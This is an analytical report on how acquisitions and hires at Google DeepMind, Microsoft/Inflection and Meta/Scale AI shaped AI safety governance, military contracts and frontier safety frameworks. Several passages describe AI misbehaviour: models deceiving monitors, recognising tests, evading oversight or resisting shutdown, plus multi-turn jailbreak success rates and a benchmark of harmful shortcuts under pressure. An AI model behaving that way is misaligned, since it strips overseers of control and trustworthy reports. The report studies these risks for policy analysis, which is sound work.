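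On 4 February 2025, with Hassabis's support, Google removed both exclusions, giving up an old safeguard against military AI. Hassabis and Manyika announced the new principles in a joint post, in which they argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. On the same day, Google published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added a safeguard against deceptive AI.

When an interviewer later asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands, he said he had not. He argued that the company needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could assume that democratic values would win. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he added. In his view, the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits of a use substantially outweighed the risk of harm, within international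 law and human rights.

Turner replies that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't later talk themselves out of it. A company that promises only to weigh benefits against harms can approve nearly anything if it expects large enough benefits. Turner is right about what Google published. The company listed the forbidden uses in its principles in 2018 and removed them in 2025. Hassabis can fairly say that the general test survived, but the list had prevented Google from applying that test to weapons at all.

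Hassabis may have sincerely changed his mind about military work. He cited the state of the world, and others in the industry had moved in the same direction. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses a year earlier. But these companies were competing for the same government customers, so their agreement is weak evidence that better arguments had persuaded them.

### The Pentagon agreement

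In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google was negotiating its own agreement for classified work. In a Google DeepMind discussion channel, Turner called for the company to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted to the post with a heart. About 250 people in Google DeepMind and Google Research then signed a petition Turner wrote asking Jeff Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the same limits.

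Dean went further in public than Google's other executives by signing a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, which 18 people from Google DeepMind also signed. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the Google signatures added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. The employees may have made the deal less attractive to the customer for a few weeks.

Turner also spent vacation days writing a 25-page alternative. It proposed that a review body of seven senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, advise on military contracts. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services and AI to other organisations, would have two seats. The body could delay a deal by up to ten days but not veto it. If management overruled its advice, Google would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI staff. This was a much smaller request than the one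 DeepMind's leaders had once made, for a board that could outvote Alphabet.

Dean did not take up the idea at a lunch in March. Turner messaged Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis said to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed Turner to their own staff, who said a response would take months. Meanwhile, managers who expected Google to refuse an unrestricted deal told Turner not to worry. More than 600 employees signed another letter asking Pichai to reject all classified AI contracts.

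In late April, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement includes a statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner considers the restrictions non-binding and weaker than those OpenAI obtained.

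Google says that giving the government access to its commercial models on standard industry terms is a responsible way to support national security. However, in February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though its official reason was a lack of resources. Such a review can block a project whose purpose is obvious, but under an agreement covering every lawful use, Google may never learn about the uses its reviewers would have rejected.

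The laboratory's staff built the models, but Google Cloud and Google's senior management were responsible for selling them. Hassabis could send a proposal to policy staff and Dean could sign a legal brief, but neither step gave researchers a vote on the contract. Hundreds of signatures showed Pichai that the deal would upset people he needed, but he was free to decide that it was worth it.

Turner is a partisan witness who resigned after losing the argument, and says readers cannot check the essay's descriptions of private conversations. Even without those conversations, it is clear that the employees lost, because they asked for binding limits and the reported terms contain none.

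The agreement does bear on catastrophe risk in one way, because it takes a safeguard away from the laboratory that designed it. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. Google lists such monitoring among the safeguards it might apply to high-risk internal uses. But classified networks are normally cut off from commercial ones, so Google's staff can't monitor a model that runs there. *Why I left Google DeepMind* argues that unless the military trains its own monitors, a deceptive model would have weak oversight and access to powerful people. Military experts could do the monitoring, and Turner hopes they will.

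### Resignations and the union drive

Turner left after Google signed, and by July knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, a director who worked on Android security. A note added to *Why I left Google DeepMind* on 5 August says that Dean had since left Google and had honoured his pledge. Dean may also have had other reasons for leaving. He left after Google signed the contract, so either he never threatened to leave or the threat failed to stop the deal.

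More people left that autumn, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in the London office, who resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and became uneasy when she learned that Google was supplying AI tools to Israel's military. She used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement. Biddle contrasts her with researchers who had quit other jobs because they feared AI might turn against humanity. Liguori's farewell letter criticised the race to deploy AI agents, but her main concern was what armies would do with the technology now.

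EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported on 24 October that two researchers had left, and cited the BBC's report that others had gone or were preparing to go. By then, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including Google. Those agreements weaken the employees' bargaining position because the Pentagon could replace Google with a competitor, but the employees keep some leverage because Google would find it harder to replace its best researchers.

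In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 London employees were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the abandoned weapons pledge. Liguori also spoke to Biddle about unions as a means of dissent. A union could coordinate a strike and protect people who speak up. Recognition alone would not give it a say over the company's contracts, because British law can require an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

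If the people most opposed to military work keep leaving, the laboratory's remaining staff will be more comfortable with it. The effect on catastrophe risk is harder to predict. Turner, who worked on AI safety, and Liguori, who worked on power grids, both left over the contract, but they probably had different views of extinction.

### Trust or governance

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist then still at Google DeepMind, drew a broader lesson, which he made the title of his 2026 essay, *Trust is not Governance*. The essay traces the safeguards from the 2014 ethics board, which met once, through the 2018 weapons exclusions and their removal in 2025, to the 2026 Pentagon contract. After failing to win independence, Hassabis had chosen to build trust with Google's leaders, and Kirsch calls the contract the litmus test of that choice. Turner separately reached the same conclusion and, in a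 shorter version of the essay for Transformer, asks what Hassabis's place among Google's decision-makers has produced.

A defender of Hassabis could argue that he may have prevented worse terms, or used his influence on matters he considered more important, such as the release of Gemini 4 Argon. Turner replies that the Pentagon's terms could hardly have been worse.

The contract is a fair test of whether personal trust can protect a promise. DeepMind's founders sold their company on a condition about military use, and twelve years later that condition did not stop the sale of its technology to the Pentagon. The contract is weaker evidence of how much influence Hassabis had, because he may not have used his influence. By 2026 he was publicly arguing for work with governments, and nothing on record shows that he opposed the deal. If he supported the deal, Pichai had no need to overrule him,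 and the staff who relied on him to defend the promise had lost their advocate before negotiations began. A formal board could also have changed its position, but only through a vote of its members.

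## A team hired without its company: Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman and Hassabis spent years trying to get Google to give DeepMind an independent board. In March 2024 Suleyman joined Microsoft and brought almost all the staff of his next company, Inflection, with him. The published terms of that deal contain no safety conditions, so any influence the team's view of risk has had at Microsoft came from the people themselves and the jobs they were given.

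### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million. The Information reported that most of it was for a licence to sell Inflection's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Other press reports divided the sum into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The CMA found that Microsoft had paid for the licence and the promise separately, but blacked out the amounts in its published decision.

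Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Inflection would use the fee to give some investors 1.5 times what they had put in. At that rate, $650 million would repay about $433 million of investment. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in cash and cloud credit nine months earlier, so the fee can't have repaid everyone on those terms. The shareholders had to give up their legal claims, and the payments gave them a reason to agree. The published terms didn't make any payment depend on how Microsoft would treat dangerous models.

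Safeguards are hard to negotiate in a licence-and-hire deal. To buy DeepMind, Google had to sign a contract with its owners, who could insist on conditions. Microsoft instead made a separate job offer to each Inflection employee. Suleyman might have asked for a safety clause in his employment contract, but such a clause would normally end when he left, and his colleagues could not have enforced it. The team could have refused to move until Microsoft promised an oversight board, but there is no public sign that anyone tried.

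Two of Inflection's three co-founders had experience with such a demand. Suleyman had helped negotiate with Google, and Reid Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both Inflection and Microsoft, had pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind leave Google. The absence of a safeguard fits the conclusion Mallaby attributes to Suleyman and Hassabis, that personal influence works better than formal structures.

### When hiring a team counts as a merger

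The CMA opened its investigation on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal seven weeks later, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The regulator first had to decide whether the deal was a merger. Under British law, a merger occurs when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and an enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business. A buyer can therefore acquire an enterprise without acquiring a company, but "bare assets", such as equipment or the labour of unconnected recruits, are not an enterprise.

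The CMA took its test from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a failed ferry company whose ships had gone to the operator of the Channel Tunnel. The CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately, and whether the extra value came from Inflection having already combined those people and that technology.

Microsoft argued that it had gained only parts of a business. Each employee had resigned individually, the offers did not depend on a minimum number accepting, and some people had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. The licence only allowed the recruits to use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned its products and could do what it liked with them.

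The CMA disagreed, finding that Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects, priorities and ways of working that could start on Microsoft's products at once. It considered the team's know-how enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence, because AI technology soon goes out of date unless people who understand it keep developing it. The CMA still approved the deal because Pi had few users and rivals could easily copy its features.

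"Ways of working" is close in meaning to "risk culture", although the CMA was looking for continuity in products and did not study safety. Its test still helps distinguish a shared culture from a collection of individual opinions. Suppose a start-up's forty engineers try every Friday to make their chatbot give dangerous advice, and any of them can hold back Monday's update. If forty companies each hire one of these engineers, the practice probably disappears. If one company hires all forty, they can resume the tests, but they lose the right to hold back updates, which made the tests effective, unless the new employer also grants it.

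It is also unclear how far Inflection's staff shared a view about catastrophe that they could bring to Microsoft. A witness whose name the CMA redacted described handpicking them for their interest and skill in consumer AI products. Their common aim was "creating a personal AI for everyone". Suleyman's opinions are well documented, but his employees may have joined to build a good chatbot rather than because they shared those opinions.

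### Promises left behind

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased model files from theft, let outsiders report flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do. Suleyman attended for Inflection, and Brad Smith attended as Microsoft's president. The Inflection staff who moved to Microsoft eight months later therefore joined a company that had made the same commitments.

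Inflection's promises and legal form did not transfer to Microsoft with the people it hired. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Microsoft remained an ordinary corporation.

| | Inflection after the deal | Microsoft after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Its own signature still applies | Its own signature applies, but not Inflection's |
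| Duty to weigh a public purpose | Remains | No equivalent |
| Models and technology | Ownership | A licence to use them |
| Knowledge of how to test and repair the models | Mostly lost | Gained with the staff |
| Final say over releasing Inflection's models | Its new chief executive, Sean White | None, except over what Microsoft itself sells |

The deal thus left Inflection responsible for promises it was less able to keep. Suppose that in May 2024 an outsider had found a way to make Inflection's newest model explain how to build a weapon. Inflection had promised to deal with such reports, but most of the people who knew how worked for Microsoft by then. The two companies had foreseen part of this problem. According to the CMA, Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection a team of Inflection's former employees for engineering and technical support, but only for a transition period.

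The main White House commitments applied only to future models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other models then available. By Inflection's own figures, its last model before the deal came close to GPT-4 but did not surpass it, so the company may never have released a model they covered.

Inflection signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, after its staff had left and a day after it announced its new management team. Microsoft, Google and thirteen other organisations also signed. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework setting out what levels of risk would be intolerable, and to stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels. That November, White told the news site TechCrunch that Inflection was no longer trying to build next-generation models. In March 2025, a month after the deadline for publishing the frameworks, the research group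 METR compared those of twelve companies, including Microsoft but not Inflection.

Little harm seems to have followed, because Inflection had stopped competing and Microsoft had made the same pledges. The result could be much worse if the smaller company's promises were stricter. A laboratory might pledge never to let its models run without human supervision, then lose all its researchers to a company that had made no such pledge. The pledge would still bind the laboratory, but its former researchers could legally build unsupervised models for their new employer.

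### What each side believed before the deal

Suleyman set out his view in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar. Its central idea is containment, the ability to monitor, restrict and if necessary shut down a technology. The book argues that profit, national rivalry, scientific openness and personal ambition work against containing AI and synthetic biology, but that societies must contain them anyway. Its proposals include independent audits, international treaties and using choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to gain time.

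Suleyman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023, but that September he told MIT Technology Review that talk of existential risk had distracted people from practical matters such as privacy and bias. In the same interview, he made an exception for AI that rewrites its own code without supervision, and suggested that such work might need a licence, as handling anthrax does.

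He did not want his own company to slow down either. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2023 that Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the leading ones within 18 months. He thought size alone was not the danger and that developers should worry more about autonomy and self-improvement. That view is consistent, but a company selling a chatbot can follow it with little restraint.

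Microsoft had a longer record of written policy. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* dates the first draft of its AI principles to 2016 and their adoption to 2018, four years before Inflection existed. The principles, which include fairness, privacy, reliability and safety, suit a company that sells software to banks and hospitals. None of them deals specifically with losing control of a powerful system.

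Microsoft was also in a hurry. In February 2023 it launched a Bing chatbot based on an OpenAI model, and Nadella said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Within days the chatbot had produced threats and declarations of love, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Microsoft's most capable models came from OpenAI, whose researchers had already made many of the choices about how to train them. The Week's *Microsoft pursues digital intelligence 'aligned to human values' in shift from OpenAI* traces this dependence to a partnership that began in 2019.

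The two sides therefore disagreed less than DeepMind's founders and Larry Page had. Both had signed the extinction statement and were building products as fast as they could. Suleyman brought a preference for systems that people can restrict and switch off, even if that makes them somewhat less capable.

### A framework from Microsoft's side

Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. Under it, staff test the company's most capable models for three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously. They rate the risk from low to critical, and senior executives or their delegates decide whether to deploy each model. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough.

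No public evidence connects the former Inflection staff to this framework. Microsoft had promised one in Seoul and would have had to produce it even if it had hired none of them. The framework applies across the company, including to any sufficiently capable model that Suleyman's division builds. No pause under it is publicly known, but this is weak evidence either way because Microsoft was not building frontier models for most of the period.

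### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft launched Suleyman's own programme nine months later. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported in November that he would lead a new Superintelligence team, and that Karén Simonyan and other senior researchers would shift their attention to it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at most intellectual work. Suleyman used "humanist" to mean AI that stays subordinate to people and serves their purposes, with limits on its autonomy.

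*Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the Microsoft AI essay that introduced the programme, reuses the vocabulary of *The Coming Wave*. Under the heading "Containment is necessary", it raises the question of how people could control, "let alone align", a system built to keep getting smarter than they are. The essay puts containment before alignment, and the order matters because alignment means giving a system aims that are safe for people, whereas containment limits what it can do if its aims turn out to be wrong. DeepMind's safety researchers put alignment first in their 2025 paper.

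*Microsoft forms superintelligence team under AI chief Suleyman* quotes Suleyman as writing that Microsoft was "not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits". He also described a collective action problem, in which developers of less safe systems may move faster. If safeguards slow a laboratory's progress by a quarter, it will take two years to get where a less careful rival gets in eighteen months. Customers who want the best model will go to the rival, and the careful laboratory's managers will face pressure to drop the safeguards.

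The acquired team's influence is plain here, because its leader wrote the essay and Microsoft published it. But the essay isn't binding and includes no test for when Microsoft should stop. Its immediate effect was to add a large company to the race. Someone who shares Suleyman's fears could welcome a more careful competitor or regret having another competitor at all.

### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

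Suleyman's division followed with a more concrete document on 14 September 2026, a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Revell put its length at 37 pages in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). It is separate from Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which sets rules for customers.

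Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, reports that the draft requires a model to follow the code first, then the policies of the business that deploys it, and then the user's wishes. The model must never resist correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. Before it works by itself, people must set a point at which it stops, and it may not continue past that point without new authorisation. Text that a model finds on a website or receives from another AI system carries no authority, so a hidden instruction on a web page should not redirect it. If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task.

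These rules define containment as behaviour that outsiders could test. An auditor could give a model an hour-long job, tell it to stop after ten minutes, and see whether it does. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) also lists prohibitions on helping with weapons of mass destruction and on offensive cyber operations. Microsoft cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as the reason for urgency, so events outside the company influenced the timing of the rules and perhaps their content.

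The code covers the MAI family, the models that Suleyman's division develops. Hennis notes that it does not extend to other models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them. A person who uses Copilot may get an answer from an MAI model or from another developer's model, and only the MAI model has to follow the code. If MAI models answered one in ten of the requests that Microsoft's products handle, nine in ten answers would fall outside the code even if the MAI models followed it perfectly.

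The draft has not stopped or delayed anything, because Microsoft does not yet train models on it. The company opened a six-week consultation and planned to publish a revised version around the end of 2026, which would guide development from 2027. Hennis says the code does not replace Microsoft's internal governance processes. Microsoft's framework can halt a model from Suleyman's division, but the division's code does not bind the rest of the company.

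### Who decides which models Microsoft builds

For Suleyman's first nineteen months at Microsoft, his views could shape only some of the company's AI work, because its agreement with OpenAI did not allow it to pursue AGI by itself. The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. Briefly's *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI that won't be terrible* quotes the new term, which lets Microsoft "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". Microsoft announced its Superintelligence team within about ten days of the revision.

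Before the revision, Suleyman could shape how Copilot behaved but had no superintelligence programme to make safe. He gained authority over potentially dangerous models only when Microsoft decided to build them. This is awkward for a believer in containment, because his authority grows as Microsoft develops more of the technology he wants to contain.

The revised contract also required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. DeepMind's reported agreement with Google may have lacked such a panel. The panel's finding affected what Microsoft could use and what the two companies owed each other, but neither Suleyman nor the panel got a veto over an OpenAI release.

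Microsoft then changed Suleyman's job. GeekWire, the technology site that published *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026), reported earlier in 2026 that Microsoft had promoted a former Snap executive within a reorganised Copilot business while Suleyman moved to AI models. He lost influence over a product with very many users. But for catastrophe risk, working on models is arguably the better post, because the most dangerous abilities arise in the models.

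By August 2026, only nine months after Microsoft had named Suleyman leader of the Superintelligence team, Ali Farhadi was leading it. Farhadi had previously run the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, and other researchers from there joined the team too. In an interview with Foley (2026) for *Microsoft 2.5*, he described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency, in which Microsoft builds its own frontier models and adapts them to particular industries. Suleyman remained chief executive of Microsoft AI, so he may still have had the final word on the team's direction.

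New recruits can change a team's overall view without persuading anyone, simply by changing who is on it. Farhadi's old institute was known for publishing its models in full so that anyone could study or alter them. Nobody can recall a model once it is published this way, so open publication is hard to combine with containment. The newcomers may have dropped this policy when they joined a company that sells its models, or they may never have applied it to systems they thought dangerous. Either way, by 2026 Inflection's staff were no longer the only outside group shaping Microsoft's most ambitious AI research.

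### The warnings and the plans

Suleyman's public statements grew more alarming over his time at Microsoft, although a founder who joins a large company might be expected to become less worried, or at least quieter. In September 2026 he said that AI could become a "silicon species" that rivals humans (Euronews, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns*, 2026). Three years earlier he had treated existential risk as a distraction. He also spoke of a possible "catastrophic threat to human civilization" while at Microsoft (TechRadar, *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*).

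Suleyman may have responded to evidence, since AI systems had become far more capable and had taken part in serious cyberattacks. Others in the industry were also more worried. Bishop noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower development when Microsoft published its code. Suleyman also had a commercial reason to speak up, because a company behind its rivals can use safety to distinguish its models. The two motives are compatible, and his unusually specific worry about self-improving AI predates his time at Microsoft.

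His dispute with Anthropic is a better test of his authority than his general warnings. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the way Anthropic trains its model Claude could make AI impossible to control. He objects to treating AI as though it might be conscious, presumably because people would hesitate to shut down something they believed could suffer. Yet Microsoft had begun offering Claude in Copilot a year earlier and had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. If his judgement governed Microsoft's choice of suppliers, the company would probably drop Claude or demand changes to its training. His division's code requires neither, because Claude is not an MAI model.

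Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that leading laboratories should coordinate on safety and disclose their models' capabilities to third parties. Coordination would address the collective action problem he described in his 2025 essay, because a laboratory loses less by being careful when its rivals have to be careful too. It would also let Microsoft wait for its rivals before giving anything up.

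In November 2026 Suleyman warned that AI that improves AI is a dangerous capability. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) contrasts his warning with Microsoft's conduct, as the company was still racing towards the frontier and putting AI agents into Windows 11. The agents are the weaker example, because a program that sorts files on a home computer can cause trouble but doesn't develop better AI. Farhadi's plan for self-sufficiency is closer to the danger Suleyman described, because a company trying to catch up at the frontier has a strong reason to let its models do as much of the research as they can.

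The code would not prevent this even if Microsoft enforced it strictly, because its rules about autonomy cover whether the model obeys people. Researchers could authorise an MAI model to improve the next MAI model for a week, check the results on Friday, and authorise another week. If the model stops whenever they tell it to and hides nothing, it follows the rules while doing what makes Suleyman nervous. To limit Microsoft, a rule would have to apply to the researchers, for example by capping how much of the work they may hand to the model before an outside review. The company's framework could do some of this through its autonomy tests, but its executives would decide whether the risk was too high.

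There may be little time to write such a limit. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Suleyman predicted models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. If he is right, Microsoft will have at most two years of development under the revised code before its models, or a competitor's, reach that point.

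## A hired chief executive and a minority stake: Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, along with a small group of his colleagues. Well over a thousand employees stayed at Scale. Any influence Scale's view of risk has had at Meta has therefore come through a few people and the authority Mark Zuckerberg gave them. Microsoft, by contrast, hired nearly everyone at Inflection, so that team could have brought a shared risk culture with it.

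None of the reported terms concerned safety. Scale prepared training data and tested models for other companies, so it had no powerful model of its own that needed a safeguard. To get a safeguard, Wang would have had to ask Meta to accept limits on its existing business, and Zuckerberg had refused DeepMind's founders when they asked for conditions on technology he didn't yet own.

Zuckerberg wanted Wang because Meta was behind. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Zuckerberg phoned Wang in April 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models had a lukewarm reception. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was that a few very talented people matter more than a large staff, and its second was to be willing to start from scratch. Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in October 2026.

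### What Wang believed

The best evidence of Wang's view of AI risk before the deal is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. The paper warns of rival states, terrorists who misuse AI, and AI that escapes human control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about conflict between states. Suppose China learns that an American laboratory is close to building superintelligence. The Americans might use it to dominate China, or they might lose control of it and endanger everyone, including people in China. Either prospect gives the Chinese government a reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,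 and argues that governments should make it stable. It also argues that they should keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by guarding advanced chips and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computers could run it.

The paper describes loss of control as a serious danger, especially if AI systems start doing AI research faster than people can follow. But the main restraint it describes is a rival government's threat to sabotage a reckless project. An executive could agree with the whole paper and still build superintelligence as fast as possible, reasoning that governments are responsible for stopping a project that goes too far. Governments would also have to notice in time, which would be hard if the decisive advance were better software running in an ordinary data centre.

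Wang's other public statements were mostly about competition with China. In January 2025 he bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post in which he told Donald Trump that America "must win the AI war". Scale also sold services to the Pentagon. Hendrycks, by contrast, had spent years working on loss of control and had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Wang put his name to a paper that treated loss of control as a serious risk, but there is little evidence of how much it worried him compared with losing to China.

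### Scale's safety researchers

Scale opened its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab in November 2023 under Summer Yue to look for weaknesses in other companies' models. For the 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, the lab's researchers asked human testers to talk models into giving forbidden answers over several messages. The testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had blocked over 90% of automated, single-message attacks. A company that relied on the automated tests would have thought its model much safer than it was.

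Most people at Scale produced training data. Employees organised the work, and a much larger number of contractors wrote and labelled the data. Nobody has published a survey of their views on AI catastrophe, and they had no particular reason to share Wang's or Yue's. Since they stayed at Scale, their views could hardly have affected Meta.

The safety researchers who moved got important jobs. Yue became director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Wang leads. She is the contact for the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which Meta published in April 2026 about the lab's first model. Cristina Menghini, Zifan Wang and Nathaniel Li, who worked with Yue on the 2024 paper, appear in the report's author list as reproduced by Pulse Augur, an AI news aggregator. Li was the contact for the next report, in July. The April list also includes people who had studied AI security at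 Meta before the deal, such as Ivan Evtimov.

The deal's clearest effect on safety at Meta is that Scale's former researchers now test Meta's models and write the public account of the results. Meta could have recruited them without paying billions for a stake in Scale, but it had not done so before it hired Scale's chief executive.

Meta's use of a safety test that Scale helped develop is weaker evidence of Scale's influence, because any developer can use a published test, with or without a stake in Scale. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers at the university and at Scale developed together. PropensityBench offers a model tools for a harmful shortcut, applies pressure such as a deadline, and records whether the model takes the shortcut. Meta's use of it fits a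 concern about loss of control, because the test measures what a model does under pressure as well as what it can do.

### Meta's position before the deal

Meta already had a frontier safety framework when Wang arrived. It had promised one at the Seoul summit and published it in February 2025. Meta (2025) committed to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack, if no safeguard could reduce the danger. It also committed not to release a model that gave attackers significant help until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

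Meta's framework did not cover loss of control. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent dangers instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks". The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but objected that the framework dealt only with misuse at a time when companies were starting to sell AI agents that act on their own.

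Meta was also the leading American company to publish the weights of its best models. People usually call this open source, although Meta did not publish everything that went into making them. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open release prevents a few companies from holding all the power and makes AI safer. But a developer can't recall a model it has published, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

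Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that releasing a model openly might not be safe if AI's capabilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025). That was about a year before he hired Wang, so later caution about open release needn't have come from Scale.

### Loss of control enters the framework

In April 2026 Meta announced a new version with a section on loss of control.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
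|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| "High" risk | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | No deployment until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| "Critical" risk | Stop development until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Continue development only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
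| Who approves a release | A "leadership team" | The chief AI officer, with a Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Public account | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for every frontier release |

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta looks for two earlier failures that could lead to it. The first is being unable to tell before deployment whether a model is safe, either because AI research is moving faster than Meta's tests or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second is being unable to monitor a model in use, because the model disables or learns to avoid the monitor. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing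 as intended and nobody could regain control.

Meta's conditions for developing a model with critical risk are not clearly weaker than before, although the label changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", which sounds like a retreat. In 2025 Meta could resume development once it had identified adequate safeguards, whereas in 2026 it also has to put them in place and test them. A model can now count as critical because of what might happen during development, before anyone outside the company uses it.

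Both versions cover only catastrophes that nobody could cause with existing tools, but in 2026 Meta also specified that existing tools do not include general-purpose AI. Without that exclusion, a developer could argue, as Google allows itself to do when deciding on releases, that its model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. Meta's definition of a catastrophe now rules out that argument, though Meta still compares its models with others when it assesses them.

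Wang's influence could explain the new section. He had written about AI research outpacing human control, he took charge of Meta's models ten months before the section appeared, and his staff tested for the danger it describes. The details about models that recognise tests or evade monitors are what one would expect from people who had spent years testing models at Scale.

But other recruits could have brought the same ideas. In June 2025 Zuckerberg sent staff a list of eleven new researchers, seven of them from OpenAI and others from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most were known for building models rather than for safety work, but they came from companies whose frameworks already covered AI acting autonomously or deceiving its developers. Shengjia Zhao, one of the OpenAI recruits, became the new organisation's chief scientist and later signed the 2026 statement on preparing for a slowdown.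 Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known sceptic of such fears, had left by then.

California law is a still simpler explanation. Its requirements for large developers took effect three months before Meta's new framework. They count a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, require summaries of the risks from internal use, and protect whistleblowers. Meta's framework deals with all three. Google and Microsoft had also covered deceptive or autonomous AI without hiring anyone from Scale.

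Meta would therefore probably have added something about loss of control even if Wang had stayed at Scale. Commercial reasons explain less of this change, although a company selling AI to businesses would want a document at least as thorough as its competitors'. Scale's former staff may have made the section more specific than the law required, and early drafts with the writers' names on them would show whether they did.

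### Wang's power to approve a release

The framework defines Wang's authority fairly precisely, though Meta's public profile of him describes it vaguely. He and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards are applied. He supervises the director and must provide enough money, staff and computing power for the role. He also approves deployments. Neither Hassabis nor Suleyman has such a clear published right to decide whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release.

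Meta's wording leaves it unclear whether the chief AI officer must approve every model. One passage says that the chief AI officer *or* the director will approve a model or ask for more tests, while another requires the chief AI officer's approval. If the director wanted more testing and Wang wanted to launch, both passages would let Wang approve the launch after consulting the relevant teams, and the director has no published right to stop him. If Wang wanted more testing and the director wanted to launch, only the second passage would clearly let Wang delay the launch.

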